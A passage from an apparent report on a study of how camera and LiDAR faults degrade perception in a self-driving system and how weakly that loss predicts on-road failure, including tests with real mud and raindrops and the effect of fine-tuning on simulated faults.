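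Perception loss predicted driving failure only moderately. Steering error on the recordings correlated with failure on the road at 0.56 for the camera system, and lost detections correlated with failure at 0.40 for LiDAR. Perception loss was a worse predictor of which faults were most harmful, since the five camera settings with the largest steering errors included none of the five with the highest failure rates. That comparison may depend on how the researchers ranked ties, because most settings seem to have had only one run, and so a failure rate of either 0% or 100%.

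Individual LiDAR faults show how loose the connection can be. The second column gives the lowest share of the clean-data detections that the system kept at any strength:

| LiDAR fault | Detections kept | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 23% | Passed at the weakest of three strengths, then collided |
| Beams removed | 65% | Passed at the weakest strength, then collided |
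| Random points removed, MultiCorrupt version | 65% | Completed the route at full strength |
| Regions cut out | 91% | Completed the route at full strength |
| Points thinned, another version | 94% | Passed at the weakest strength, then collided |
| Impulse noise | 95% | Failed at every strength |

Removing beams and removing random points reduced detections by the same share, but only removing beams led to collisions. With about one run per setting, chance could explain some of these differences. The study's explanation is that vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared in the LiDAR data, which can prevent the planner from settling on a path. Under the earlier assumptions, a car travelling at 20 km/h stops in about 5 metres, so losing distant objects should matter little, but briefly failing to detect a nearby parked car can cause a crash.

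The researchers also drove with real mud and raindrops on the windscreen. The original camera system failed all three runs in each condition, after 43% to 60% of the route with mud and 35% to 61% with raindrops. Simulated raindrops at full strength had not stopped it, although that test used a shorter route. After fine-tuning on simulated faults, the system completed every run in both conditions, so training on imperfect simulations helped on this street. Neither system on the car fused its sensors, and the study did not include radar, so comparable closed-loop evidence for three-sensor fusion is still missing.
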